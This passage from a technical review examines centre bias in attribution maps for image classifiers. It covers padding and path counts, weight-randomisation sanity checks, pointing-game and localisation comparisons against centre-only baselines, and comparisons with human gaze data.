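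The fall from 0.81 to 0.36 exaggerates the role of padding. Removing the padding after training gives the network activations that its weights weren't trained for, which could damage other information too. The VGG-5 comparison is fairer because each network was trained with the padding it used. Padding with zeros still gave the strongest position signal, but the network without padding reached 0.43. Wrap-around padding gave a slightly stronger signal than no padding, so a network can treat positions differently even when every pixel has the same number of paths. Islam, Kowal and colleagues suggest that this happens because opposite sides of a photograph often don't match, which creates a visible seam.

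*Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) looked for individual units that respond to padding and concluded that the vast majority of models trained with a fixed kind of padding, such as zeros, probably have them.

These studies show that position information is available, but not that a classifier uses it to favour the centre. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017), a paper on gaze prediction, comes closer. It trained convolutional networks to draw a white square in the middle of a black image from inputs that were either uniform or pure noise. All of them learned to, and those with larger receptive fields drew the square more accurately. When the training images were random crops, the networks could not learn the square, because the distance from the padding to the target kept changing.

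Training directly rewarded those networks for marking the centre. For a classifier, the reward is weaker and depends on whether the labelled objects are usually central. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) suggests that zero padding and max pooling may be why networks have trouble with objects near the edges, and proposes placing objects there during training. If a network has learned to rely on the centre, its gradients may be larger there for a reason unrelated to the number of paths. Random cropping or well-distributed objects might weaken this learned reliance, but would not restore the missing paths.

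### Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and transformers

In a Grad-CAM map, a border effect would have to come from the activations of the last convolutional layer. In a linear network with random weights, the expected squared activation at a position is proportional to the number of paths leading into it. With zero padding, the path counts are the same as before, for example 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 after two layers. Without padding, every remaining position receives all nine paths. In this simple model, a network without padding would have the most central gradient map of all the treatments in the table, but its activations would not fade towards the border. This prediction is based on the arithmetic, not on measurements of Grad-CAM.

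Trained networks can depart from the prediction in either direction. *Mind the Pad* examined the feature maps of a traffic-light detector for an entirely black input. The average map after the second layer was even except for a one-pixel frame, darker on the left and brighter on the other three sides. Deeper layers turned this frame into several bright and dark lines, some of which hid real traffic lights. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) reports that zero padding occasionally causes high activations along the border. Its attribution method multiplies activations by gradients, so these activations could draw attribution towards the edge. The paper sets the border gradients to zero to prevent this.

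Gavrikov and Keuper also compared maps from LayerCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM, before and after successful attacks. In normally trained networks with zero padding, the attacks moved the maps towards the centre. With the other kinds of padding, strong attacks moved them towards the edges. The kind of padding can therefore influence these maps, at least on manipulated images. The result does not show whether maps of ordinary photographs are too central.

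Integrated gradients should show some of the border effect, because it averages gradients that each have fewer paths near the edge. In a linear network the gradient is the same for every input, so the averaging changes nothing. But the method then multiplies the average by each pixel's difference from the reference input, which can alter the pattern. With a black reference, a bright sky along the top edge could hide the fade towards the border, while a dark background could make it look stronger. Testing this would require comparing the averaged gradients before and after the multiplication.

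A vision transformer usually cuts the image into separate square patches, processes each patch with the same weights and then lets every patch exchange information with every other. No window runs over the border, so a pixel at the edge has as many paths to the output as one in the middle. This is consistent with *When Random Saliency Looks Trained*, which reports that centre bias is largely absent from vision transformers and traces the bias in convolutional networks to zero padding and the growth of receptive fields.

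Path counting gives no reason to expect a centred gradient map from an untrained transformer, but a trained one could still favour the centre. It typically receives each patch's position as input, so it doesn't need padding to find the middle, and centred training photographs could teach it to rely on the patches there. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* starts from a similar hypothesis, that such a bias persists across architectures and training objectives.

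## Do untrained networks produce centred maps too?

A network with random weights has learned nothing from photographs, so if its attribution maps are centred, training can't be the cause. Researchers have computed maps from such networks since at least 2018, but their aim was to check whether attribution methods respond to what a model has learned.

### Replacing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the observation that an edge detector can produce a convincing attribution map without using any model. Its outline of a bird looks much like the output of some attribution methods. A map that stays the same when random numbers replace a model's learned weights is no more useful for debugging that model than such an outline.

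Their main test, called cascading randomisation, has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards through the network until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, this took 17 stages. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, for example, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

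The maps were compared using four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations between the maps' values, one keeping the signs and the other using absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, and the fourth compares the directions of local edges.

| Method | Result of cascading randomisation |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes |
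| Grad-CAM | The map changes, but its SSIM on Inception v3 stays among the highest |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | The bird remains visible, but the signed correlation falls to zero |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | No change |

Gradient × input, much like integrated gradients, multiplies each pixel's derivative by its value, so black areas stay blank regardless of the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients and found that the image's structure still dominated the result.

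They also analysed a network with a single convolutional layer to explain why its maps look like edge detection. Their formula for the gradient adds up nine terms, one for each position of the three-by-three window that covers the pixel. It applies only to interior pixels, so the analysis leaves out the border, where position affects the gradient. They acknowledge that a map unaffected by the weights may still depend on the architecture.

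### Disputes over the test

A faithful method can fail the test if the task is too easy. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) give the example of MNIST, where each image contains only a handwritten digit. A random network's map may highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, and a trained network's map should highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar problem with ImageNet, where the photographs usually contain one "aligned and centered" object.

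To avoid this, they joined two small ImageNet pictures in random order and fine-tuned a classifier to name whichever one belonged to a chosen group of classes. When the pictures showed an espresso and a baboon, the random network's map highlighted both, while the fine-tuned network's map highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, gave the same result as the plain gradient. The evidence consists of example maps, but the design is useful for studying centre bias because the relevant picture appears in either position at random, so a fixed central pattern can't consistently favour it.

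Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test ranks attribution methods differently from another common test. They replaced the 30 highest-attribution regions with blurred patches, one after another, and measured the effect on the class score. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients on this measure, although it does worse under randomisation.

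One reason they give is that SSIM rewards noise. It contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the factor. Pure noise therefore gets nearly the best possible score, although it explains nothing. Speckled gradient maps benefit from this too.

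The other reason is that the lower layers are still trained for most of the procedure. Suppose a layer has two equally large groups of activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other. If random weights give the strong group a positive total, the chance that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most about 3 percent, by Binder and colleagues' formula. So regions that strongly activated the trained layers will usually dominate the map even when the layers above are random. Skip connections preserve even more of the map. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34, the map barely changed, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. They conclude that the test can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

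Partial randomisation is still used. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16 and found that one method's maps hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. That result is hard to interpret because the earlier layers kept their trained weights. The paper cites the criticism and treats the test as a supplementary check.

Randomising every layer solves this problem, but the choice of similarity measure still matters. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which describes a vision transformer that produces its own attribution maps, reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the maps before and after full randomisation. Yet the rank correlation was negative, and the brightest tenths of the two maps overlapped by 10.9 percent, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. If each map's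 standard deviation is 20 percent of its mean, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of 1 / (1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.96.

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces the effect of noise through repeated sampling. Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex the map becomes after full randomisation. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses this version for satellite and aerial images. It avoids scoring the similarity of the maps from before and after randomisation, which a centre bias common to both could inflate. But if the complexity measure ignores where the bright areas are, it can't detect a map that moves from the dog to the background without becoming more complex.

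Other recent papers still compare the maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all layers and uses the rank correlation of absolute values and a measure of local edges. It omits SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers, picked at random, and uses one minus the absolute correlation between the maps. Either correlation rises if both maps are brighter in the middle.

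### Centred maps from random weights

A trained and a random network can produce similar maps partly because of the structure of the image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature salience* that attribution depends more on how much a feature stands out than on how much it reveals about the label. If so, a bright outline could appear in both maps because it is prominent in the photograph.

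*When Random Saliency Looks Trained*, an ICML 2026 paper, identifies position as another reason. It reports that convolutional networks with random weights produce maps concentrated in the centre, even when the input is random. The result for random inputs is more informative. A random network's map of a photograph may be centred because the subject is in the centre and has the strongest edges. Random inputs have no subject, so a consistent concentration in the centre must come from the network or the attribution method.

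The paper's ablations change one design choice at a time and trace the bias to components such as zero padding and receptive field growth. This broadly fits the path-counting explanation, which predicts that wrap-around padding should remove the bias and simply deleting the zeros should make it worse. The trained video model in *AdaSpot* gives some independent support, since its activations showed no centre bias with replicate padding in any experiment or with any random seed.

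In the ICML paper, the bias is largely absent from vision transformers and from multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. Simple theory predicts this for perceptrons. Each pixel has its own random weights, drawn from the same distribution, so no position has an advantage. Adebayo and colleagues note that in the simplest case, a linear model with random weights, the gradient map is white noise.

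Transformers can still treat positions differently despite this result. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) describes positional biases in vision transformers that are unrelated to the meaning of the image and can come from positional encoding, the signal that identifies where each patch belongs. This finding concerns the models' internal features, so it doesn't contradict the ICML paper, but it is a reason to test trained transformers separately.

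### Moving the object to a corner

The ICML paper also introduces a corner-shift benchmark, which measures how attribution changes when an object moves from the middle to a corner. (*Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* also compared maps of shifted objects, to study the effect of training data.)

A Center-Shift Index summarises the change. The paper's abstract gives neither its formula nor any effect sizes, but a simple measure of the same kind can illustrate the idea. Let m be the map's centre of mass when the object is in the middle, m′ its centre of mass after the move, and d the vector by which the object moved. Then

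shift = (m′ − m) · d / |d|²

is 0 if the map's centre of mass stays where it was and 1 if it moves as far as the object. If the object moves 80 pixels and the map's centre of mass moves 20 pixels in the same direction, the shift is 0.25. A map would have this value if 75 percent of its attribution belonged to a fixed central pattern and the other 25 percent followed the object.

The paper found that training can move attribution partly towards the object's new position, while the maps of random networks still depend mostly on the architecture. A random network's shift on the measure above may not be exactly 0, because its map can also contain the object's edges, which move with the object. It is therefore more useful to compare the trained and random networks on the same pair of images. Without effect sizes, it is unclear how much of a typical trained network's map stays in the centre.

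### Similarity after removing the profile

In the randomisation test, if a trained and a random network both produce maps that are brighter in the middle, part of the similarity between the maps comes from that shared positional profile. The ICML paper suggests that this helps explain the resemblance seen in earlier studies. Removing the profile before measuring similarity would therefore make sense, but this correction is inferred from the results above and is not an established part of the test. The closest precedent is Binder and colleagues' proposal to exclude the part of a map that randomisation can't change, such as whatever passes through a skip connection.

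A small calculation shows when the correction would matter. Suppose two gradient maps consist of independent, normally distributed noise and share only a spatial profile, in which the typical size of the values falls from 1 at the centre to 0.48 in the corners. This is the profile of a small three-layer network with zero padding, stretched over a larger image. The table shows the correlation between the maps' absolute values after averaging over square blocks of pixels.

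| Block size | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Single pixels | 0.06 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.51 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.81 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.94 |

The profile hardly affects the correlation between speckled maps, but it accounts for nearly all of the pattern in heavily smoothed ones, because averaging removes the noise and leaves it behind. Speckle could therefore be one reason the plain gradient passed the 2018 test, even if both networks favoured the centre. The same maps could look alike if they were blurred or if their overall shape were judged by eye.

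When the signs are kept, the correlation in this example is zero for every block size, because the profile changes the magnitude of the gradients but not their signs. Integrated gradients showed a similar contrast in 2018, with high similarity between absolute values and none between signed ones. But the experiment with random numbers showed that image structure can produce the same contrast, so the contrast isn't evidence of centre bias.

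One way to remove the profile is to subtract each network's mean map over other images. In the example, this would bring the correlation to zero for every block size. With real photographs, subtraction could also remove the effect of centred subjects. Random inputs avoid this problem for an untrained network, but they are less suitable for a trained one, which may respond quite differently to noise than to photographs.

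Comparing maps of different photographs avoids estimating the positional profile. A trained network's map of one photograph and a random network's map of another can share this profile, but not the details of a particular image. If they are almost as similar as the two networks' maps of the same photograph, most of the similarity comes from position or from subjects that are usually central. Peacock and colleagues used the same control when they compared gaze maps with fixations on other scenes.

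*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a paper on weather models, adds a further control by also comparing random networks with each other. Two such networks share the input and the architecture but have different weights. If their maps correlate at 0.9, while the trained network's map correlates at 0.6 with each of them, then training would have changed the map considerably, even though 0.6 by itself might look like a failed test.

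Random controls have been useful elsewhere in interpretability research. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that automated scores for how understandable a network's features are can be similar for trained and untrained networks, and they recommend using random baselines routinely. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare AI interpretability to a brain-scanning study in which a standard statistical analysis showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

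Guided backpropagation would probably still fail the 2018 test with the positional profile removed from its maps. The maps kept the outline of the particular bird after every weight had changed, and a fixed central pattern can't produce that outline.

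## How do attribution maps compare with a map that marks only the centre?

A few evaluations have scored attribution maps and a centre map on the same photographs. Most date from 2016 to 2022, test older convolutional networks and use labelled objects as the target. A high score in these tests means that a map highlights the object, which is not necessarily what the network relied on.

### The pointing game

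In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) introduced a method that searches for the region of an image that best preserves the class score when the rest is blurred. They compared it with older methods in the pointing game and included a baseline that always points at the centre.

Under the rules given by Rebuffi and colleagues, the method produces one map for each class of object in the photograph. A map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the object or within 15 pixels of it, and the final score is an average over classes. The photographs come from PASCAL VOC (4,952 images) and COCO (about 50,000), two collections of everyday scenes. Each has a "difficult" subset, in which the class being mapped covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

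The table shows the percentage of hits. Where there are two numbers, the first is for VGG16 and the second for ResNet50.

| Map | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 19.5 |
| Deconvolution | 67.5 / 68.6 | 44.2 / 44.7 | 30.7 / 30.0 | 23.0 / 21.9 |
| Gradient | 76.3 / 72.3 | 56.9 / 56.8 | 37.7 / 35.0 | 31.4 / 29.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 / 77.2 | 53.0 / 59.4 | 39.1 / 42.1 | 31.4 / 35.3 |
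| RISE | 86.9 / 86.4 | 75.1 / 78.8 | 50.8 / 54.7 | 45.3 / 50.0 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 / 88.9 | 76.1 / 78.7 | 51.5 / 56.5 | 45.9 / 51.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 / 90.4 | 74.0 / 82.3 | 54.2 / 57.3 | 49.0 / 52.3 |

On the full VOC set, the plain gradient beats the centre by 6.7 points with VGG16 but by only 2.7 points with ResNet50. Grad-CAM beats it by 17.0 points with VGG16 and 20.8 with ResNet50. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the model's score changes, also does much better than the centre.

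Deconvolution, a variant of the gradient map, scores lower than the centre map on the full VOC set with both networks. It scores 1.8 to 3.5 points higher than the centre map in the other three columns, so its maps still contain some information about the image. As with the gaze models that Hayes and Henderson tested, a map can do worse than position alone and still reflect image content.

Guided backpropagation beats the centre-only map in every column, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps did not change when they replaced the network's weights with random numbers. A method's lead over the centre-only map is therefore evidence that its maps depend on the image, but not that they depend on what the network has learned.

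### Why the lead depends on the dataset

The centre's score falls from 69.6 on VOC to 27.8 on COCO. One reason is that VOC marks objects with bounding boxes, while COCO uses outlines. A box around a bicycle includes the gaps in the frame and the corners around the wheels, so a point is more likely to land inside it than inside an outline.

The number of classes in a photograph also matters, because a centre map points at the same spot whether the class is "dog" or "cat". If a photograph contains three classes whose outlines don't overlap, the centre can hit at most one of them, unless another lies within the 15-pixel tolerance. When classes are marked with boxes instead, the boxes can overlap, so the centre can hit several classes at once.

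The centre is also less likely to score a hit on a small object, although the tolerance reduces this effect. A square object 20 pixels wide covers 400 pixels, but the area that counts as a hit is about 2,300 pixels, nearly six times as large. The larger area helps every method, including the centre.

A weaker centre leaves more room for a lead. One way to account for this is to divide a map's lead by the largest lead it could have had:

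share = (A_map − A_centre) / (100 − A_centre)

Here A is the percentage of hits. With VGG16, Grad-CAM's lead grows from 17.0 points on the full VOC set to 31.6 on the difficult subset, but its share barely changes, from 56 to 55 percent. On COCO the share is 37 percent for both sets. The larger lead on difficult images therefore does not mean that Grad-CAM works better on them. The plain gradient's share on ResNet50, however, rises from 9 percent on the full VOC set to 25 percent on the difficult subset. Most of its apparent weakness on the full set seems to come from the easy photographs, where the centre is very hard to beat.

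The layer at which a method computes its map can matter as much as the method. Rebuffi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM scored below a map that marks only the centre at most of the ResNet50 depths they tried. Only the last convolutional layer gave a good result. They suggest that earlier activations may respond to dogs and cats alike. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, so it can't use local differences in the gradient to tell the two animals apart.

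For the gradient, they report a score of 83.9 on the full VOC set at the best layer of ResNet50, compared with the 72.3 that Fong and colleagues measured at the pixels. This increases the lead over the centre from 2.7 to 14.3 points. Choosing the layer with the best score probably makes the 14.3 slightly optimistic, but that alone can't explain such a large difference. The finding that gradient maps barely beat the centre therefore applies to gradients at the pixels, not to gradients in general.

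### Boxes drawn from class activation maps

The pointing game uses only the highest point of a map. Weakly supervised localisation uses more of the map to find the whole object, with a network trained on image labels alone. The standard method is class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM that sums the last feature maps, each multiplied by the final layer's weight for the class.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, compared CAM, five later methods and a centred Gaussian. To turn a map into a box, they kept the pixels above a threshold and drew a box around the largest connected region. The box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two covered together. For each method, they used the threshold that worked best across the dataset.

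The width of the Gaussian does not affect this score, because changing the width has the same effect as changing the threshold. The baseline amounts to drawing the same centred box on every photograph, at the best size for the dataset. Such a box can be right surprisingly often. If it covers 60 percent of the image, it counts as correct for any object whose box lies inside it and fills at least 30 percent of the image.

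*On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (Cole, Wilber and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with a revised score that averages over three levels of required overlap, and added a new dataset, iNatLoc500, with photographs of 500 animal species. Its CAM scores for the three older datasets come from an updated evaluation by Choe's group.

| Dataset | Centre (Choe and colleagues) | CAM | Centre (Cole and colleagues) | CAM |
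|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.5 | 63.5 | 53.4 | 63.7 |
| CUB (birds) | 59.7 | 68.8 | 56.8 | 63.0 |
| OpenImages | 45.8 | 59.1 | 46.0 | 58.5 |
| iNatLoc500 | – | – | 42.8 | 60.2 |

The 2020 CAM scores are averages over three networks, and the 2022 scores are for ResNet50 only. OpenImages has outlines instead of boxes, so both studies scored how well a map ranks the object's pixels above the rest.

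CAM scores higher than the centre-only map on every dataset, by 6.2 to 17.4 points. The lead is smallest on CUB, where each photograph shows a single bird, and largest on iNatLoc500. Cole and colleagues take the centre-only map's low score on iNatLoc500 as a sign that the dataset is a harder test.

Results differ greatly between networks, which the average does not show. In the 2020 study, CAM scored 13.5 points above the centre on CUB with ResNet50 but only 2.4 above it with Inception. Hide-and-Seek, one of the later methods, scored 2 points below the centre with Inception. Averaged over all networks and datasets, CAM beat the centre by 11.5 points, and none of the five later methods improved on CAM by more than 0.2 points.

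These scores also depend on tuning. Choe and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate using a small set of photographs annotated with boxes or outlines. With randomly chosen settings, 66 percent of the results on CUB scored worse than the centre-only map. Someone who has only image labels can't tell which settings give good maps, so on a dataset like CUB they would more often than not do better with the same centred box on every picture.

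A map can locate the bird and still score low here. Choe and colleagues suspect that the networks rely on parts of the bird, because every photograph contains one and recognising birds in general doesn't help to classify the photographs. A map that marks only the head would produce a box that is too small, but it would score a hit in the pointing game.

Much better boxes were possible on CUB, where a simple network trained on only five labelled boxes per bird species scored 92.0. CAM closes 28 percent of the gap between the centre baseline's score and that result. On ImageNet, it closes 80 percent of the gap to the same kind of network, which scored 66.3 after training on ten boxes per class.

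Cole and colleagues found that training labels can change CAM's lead over the centre map even when the test photographs stay the same. Merging species into broader groups raised CAM's score on iNatLoc500 by up to 5.1 points, which increases its lead from 17.4 to 22.5. With the broadest groups, localisation got worse again, although the network classified the photographs very well. The maps broke into many pieces, and less of the activation fell on the animal. Cole and colleagues suggest that the network had switched to general features of the scene, such as land or water. CAM's score can therefore fall towards the centre's because the network uses different features, even if the method that draws the map hasn't changed.

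None of this applies directly to pixel-level gradient maps, which Choe and colleagues left out because researchers seldom use them for this task.

### When the centre wins for some kinds of object

An average can also hide differences between kinds of object. In *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016) made maps for a model that writes captions. To find the part of a photograph that matters for a word, they gave the model one region at a time and measured how probable the word remained. They then played the pointing game with phrases from human captions, such as "a small boy". The table shows the share of hits.

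| Kind of object | Random point | Centre | Caption-guided map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.240 | 0.599 | 0.690 |
| Other objects | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.427 |
| Scenes | 0.524 | 0.652 | 0.667 |
| Vehicles | 0.275 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Body parts | 0.100 | 0.201 | 0.194 |
| Clothing | 0.151 | 0.397 | 0.360 |
| Instruments | 0.179 | 0.496 | 0.458 |
| People | 0.318 | 0.647 | 0.601 |
| All phrases | 0.268 | 0.492 | 0.501 |

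The maps score almost twice as many hits as a random point, but their overall lead over the centre is less than one percentage point, and they do worse than the centre in four of the eight categories. Ramanishka and colleagues suggest that this is because people tend to be in the middle of photographs, whereas animals and other objects are more often off-centre.

A random point hits an object's box with a probability roughly equal to the share of the image the box covers, so the random score corrects for the object's size but not its position. Vehicles and other objects have similar random scores, but the centre hits vehicles much more often (0.644 compared with 0.384). A map that beats only the random score may therefore reflect just where photographers place objects.

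The same paper also reports how much of a map's total value falls inside the box. The caption-guided maps scored 0.473, compared with 0.325 for a uniform map. This larger lead is weaker evidence than the small one because the comparison leaves out a centre map and follows an earlier protocol that crops the photographs around the middle. Cropping makes the objects more central still, which would probably favour a centre map.

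### Other nulls for particular purposes

A map that explains a randomly chosen class is sometimes a more useful baseline than a centred blob. Panda, Vilas and colleagues (2024) compared attribution methods with such a map in *FovEx*. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, so the random class is nearly always wrong. The score is again the share of a map's total value inside the object's box. With ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 48.7 percent and the random-class map 38.1 percent. With a vision transformer, the figures were 41.7 and 35.7 percent.

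The random-class map gets 78 percent of Grad-CAM's score on the first network and 86 percent on the second, so most of the score doesn't depend on explaining the right class. A map for the wrong class may still highlight the object, either because the object is central or because it has the strongest features in the picture. Reporting the score of a centre-only map alongside the random-class score would help separate these two explanations.

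In medical images, findings may not usually be near the centre. On a frontal chest X-ray, the spine and heart are near the centre and the lungs lie on either side, so a centred Gaussian would be a weak baseline for a map meant to locate pneumonia. An average lesion mask would be a stronger one. Researchers would make it by aligning the outlines of lesions from other patients' scans and calculating how often each location was part of a lesion.

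Suppose that lesions always occur at one spot in the left lung or one spot in the right, equally often. A map that always peaks at the left spot would hit half of them without using the scan, while the centre would hit none. An attribution method that hit 50 percent would beat the centre by 50 percentage points but only match the average mask. The method might have learned only where lungs are, which would not help a doctor decide which lung is diseased.

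### Comparisons with human gaze

Some researchers compare attribution maps with fixation maps because they consider an explanation more plausible if it marks where people look. Gaze also has a strong centre bias, so a centre map is often harder to beat in this comparison than in the pointing game.

Panda and colleagues made this comparison on MIT1003, a set of 1,003 photographs with recorded eye movements. Their method, FovEx, blurs an image except around a few points, moves those points to where they most help the classifier, and places a Gaussian blob on each. Its maps had an NSS 14 percent higher than RISE's and 203 percent higher than Grad-CAM's. Panda and colleagues say this increases confidence that FovEx can narrow the gap between human and machine interpretation.

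However, the comparison doesn't include a centred Gaussian, so it's unclear whether any of the methods would beat one. FovEx may also benefit because its blobs are smooth, as fixation maps are. *Human versus Computer Vision* includes the missing control, although it tests gaze saliency models rather than attribution maps. It reports each model's AUC minus the AUC of a centred Gaussian on the same gaze data. In some tables, it also divides each map by the model's average map, which removes patterns common to all of that model's maps.

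Other comparisons use measures that don't correct for position. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) trained a vision-language model to attend to where people looked in first-person video. The share of the model's ten most attended image patches that fell within the human gaze area rose from 42 percent to 68 percent after this training. But gaze in first-person video is often central, so part of the improvement could come from learning to attend to the middle, and the overlap score alone can't show how much.

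*HumanVQA* partly avoids this problem by comparing how much of the image the maps cover. In its examples, some models' attribution maps were diffuse, like the gaze of people who saw the image before the question. Other models' maps concentrated on regions relevant to the question, like the gaze of people who saw the question first. But coverage measures only the size of the bright area, so it would be the same if that area moved from the relevant object to the centre.

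*Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) had GPT-4o list 20 to 25 points where people would look and told it to include "a mild centre bias". A program turned the points into a map. Agreement between this map and human gaze partly reflects the instruction. The map is also a prediction about people, not an attribution map of GPT-4o.

### What remains after removing the centre

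Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, measured the effect of such a control. They trained four captioning models, combining a convolutional or transformer image encoder with an LSTM or transformer text decoder. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes words one after another. For each word, the decoder assigns every image patch an attention weight, which determines how much that patch contributes. Attention weights differ from gradient maps, but centre bias poses the same problem for both.

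The study recorded the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. In one task they described the scene, and in the other they said what a person in the photograph was paying attention to. The centre map for each photograph was the average of all participants' fixation maps for the other 199.

Christian and colleagues used rank correlations to compare the maps with gaze. They then calculated partial correlations, which measure the agreement that remains after accounting for the centre map:

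r_partial = (r_mg − r_mc r_gc) / √((1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_gc²))

The subscripts stand for the model's map (m), gaze (g) and the centre map (c). For the model with a convolutional encoder and an LSTM decoder, the average correlations in the describing task were 0.222 between model and gaze and 0.233 between centre and gaze. Its maps had a correlation of 0.55 with the centre map across both tasks. Putting these averages into the formula gives 0.12, about half the original correlation. The study calculated the value separately for each person and image, and reports 0.109.

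The next table expresses the scores as a percentage of the agreement between two people, before and after the correction.

| Map | Describing, before | Describing, after | Social task, before | Social task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 94 | −3 | 74 | −2 |
| GBVS | 92 | 21 | 76 | 20 |
| Spectral residual | 77 | 72 | 68 | 60 |
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM | 89 | 54 | 89 | 68 |
| Transformer encoder, LSTM | 83 | 63 | 81 | 66 |
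| Convolutional encoder, transformer | 61 | 48 | 74 | 54 |
| Transformer encoder, transformer | 48 | 36 | 57 | 52 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94 | 89 | 86 | 78 |

In the describing task, the centre map predicted a person's gaze almost as well as another person's gaze did, and better than all four trained models. The trained models' agreement with gaze fell after the correction but remained statistically significant, so their attention contains information about the particular photograph.

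The correction also changes the ranking, so using only the uncorrected scores would misidentify the most informative maps. Before the correction, GBVS scored slightly higher than the best trained model in the describing task, but its maps had a correlation of 0.93 with the centre map, and the correction removed most of its score. Spectral residual, a simple model that marks unusual patterns in an image, scored lower than both models with LSTM decoders before the correction and higher than both after it. Molmo, a larger pretrained model, scored about as well as the best trained model at first and was well ahead afterwards.

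The LSTM decoders also show why a high rank correlation can be misleading. They spread their attention almost evenly, over the equivalent of 195 of the 196 patches, whereas people concentrated on about 18 to 26. A rank correlation ignores how large the differences between patches are, so a nearly flat map can score well if it is slightly brighter towards the middle. Blurring also raised every trained model's uncorrected score, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the human level.

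### A classifier that looks at one spot at a time

Gaze-CIFAR-10 is a set of eye movements recorded while people recognised objects in CIFAR-10's tiny photographs. According to *EVA* (2026), the photographs were shown enlarged to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) tests a "hard-attention" classifier on 9,116 of these images. The classifier receives a small crop of the image, chooses where to take the next one, and names the object after 12 steps. The sequence of crops, called a scanpath, can be compared with a person's fixations.

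Pan and colleagues also scored two trivial scanpaths, one that stays at the centre for all 12 steps and one that stays in a corner. Dynamic time warping measures the distance between two sequences, so lower is better, while ScanMatch measures their similarity, so higher is better.

| Scanpath | Time warping | ScanMatch | NSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 0.003 | 1.000 | 6.05 | 0.995 |
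| Always the centre | 702 | 0.300 | 1.15 | 0.652 |
| Always a corner | 2,024 | 0.013 | −0.05 | 0.541 |

Many of the trained classifiers scored close to the central stare on three of the four metrics. To correct for this, Pan and colleagues rescaled each metric so that the corner scores 0 and the person's own scanpath scores 1. They then subtracted the centre's score, averaged the four results and added a small bonus:

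GCS = ¼ Σ (M − M_centre) + 0.1 S

GCS stands for "Gaze Consistency Score", M is a rescaled metric, and S measures how closely the model's movements resemble a person's in features such as length and direction. The classifier with the highest GCS, 0.029, saw a sharp crop 8 pixels wide together with a blurred view of its surroundings. The most accurate classifier scored only 0.006. Pan and colleagues conclude that a moderate field of view produces the most human-like scanpaths and that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how human-like its scanpaths are.

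However, a classifier can have a positive score without beating the centre. The best classifier had a time-warping distance of 836, an NSS of 0.40 and an AUC of 0.681. After rescaling and subtracting the centre, these become −0.07, −0.12 and +0.06. For the four metrics to average zero, its ScanMatch score would have to be about 0.42, well above the centre's 0.30. If it was close to 0.30, the average is about −0.03, and only the movement bonus makes the total positive.

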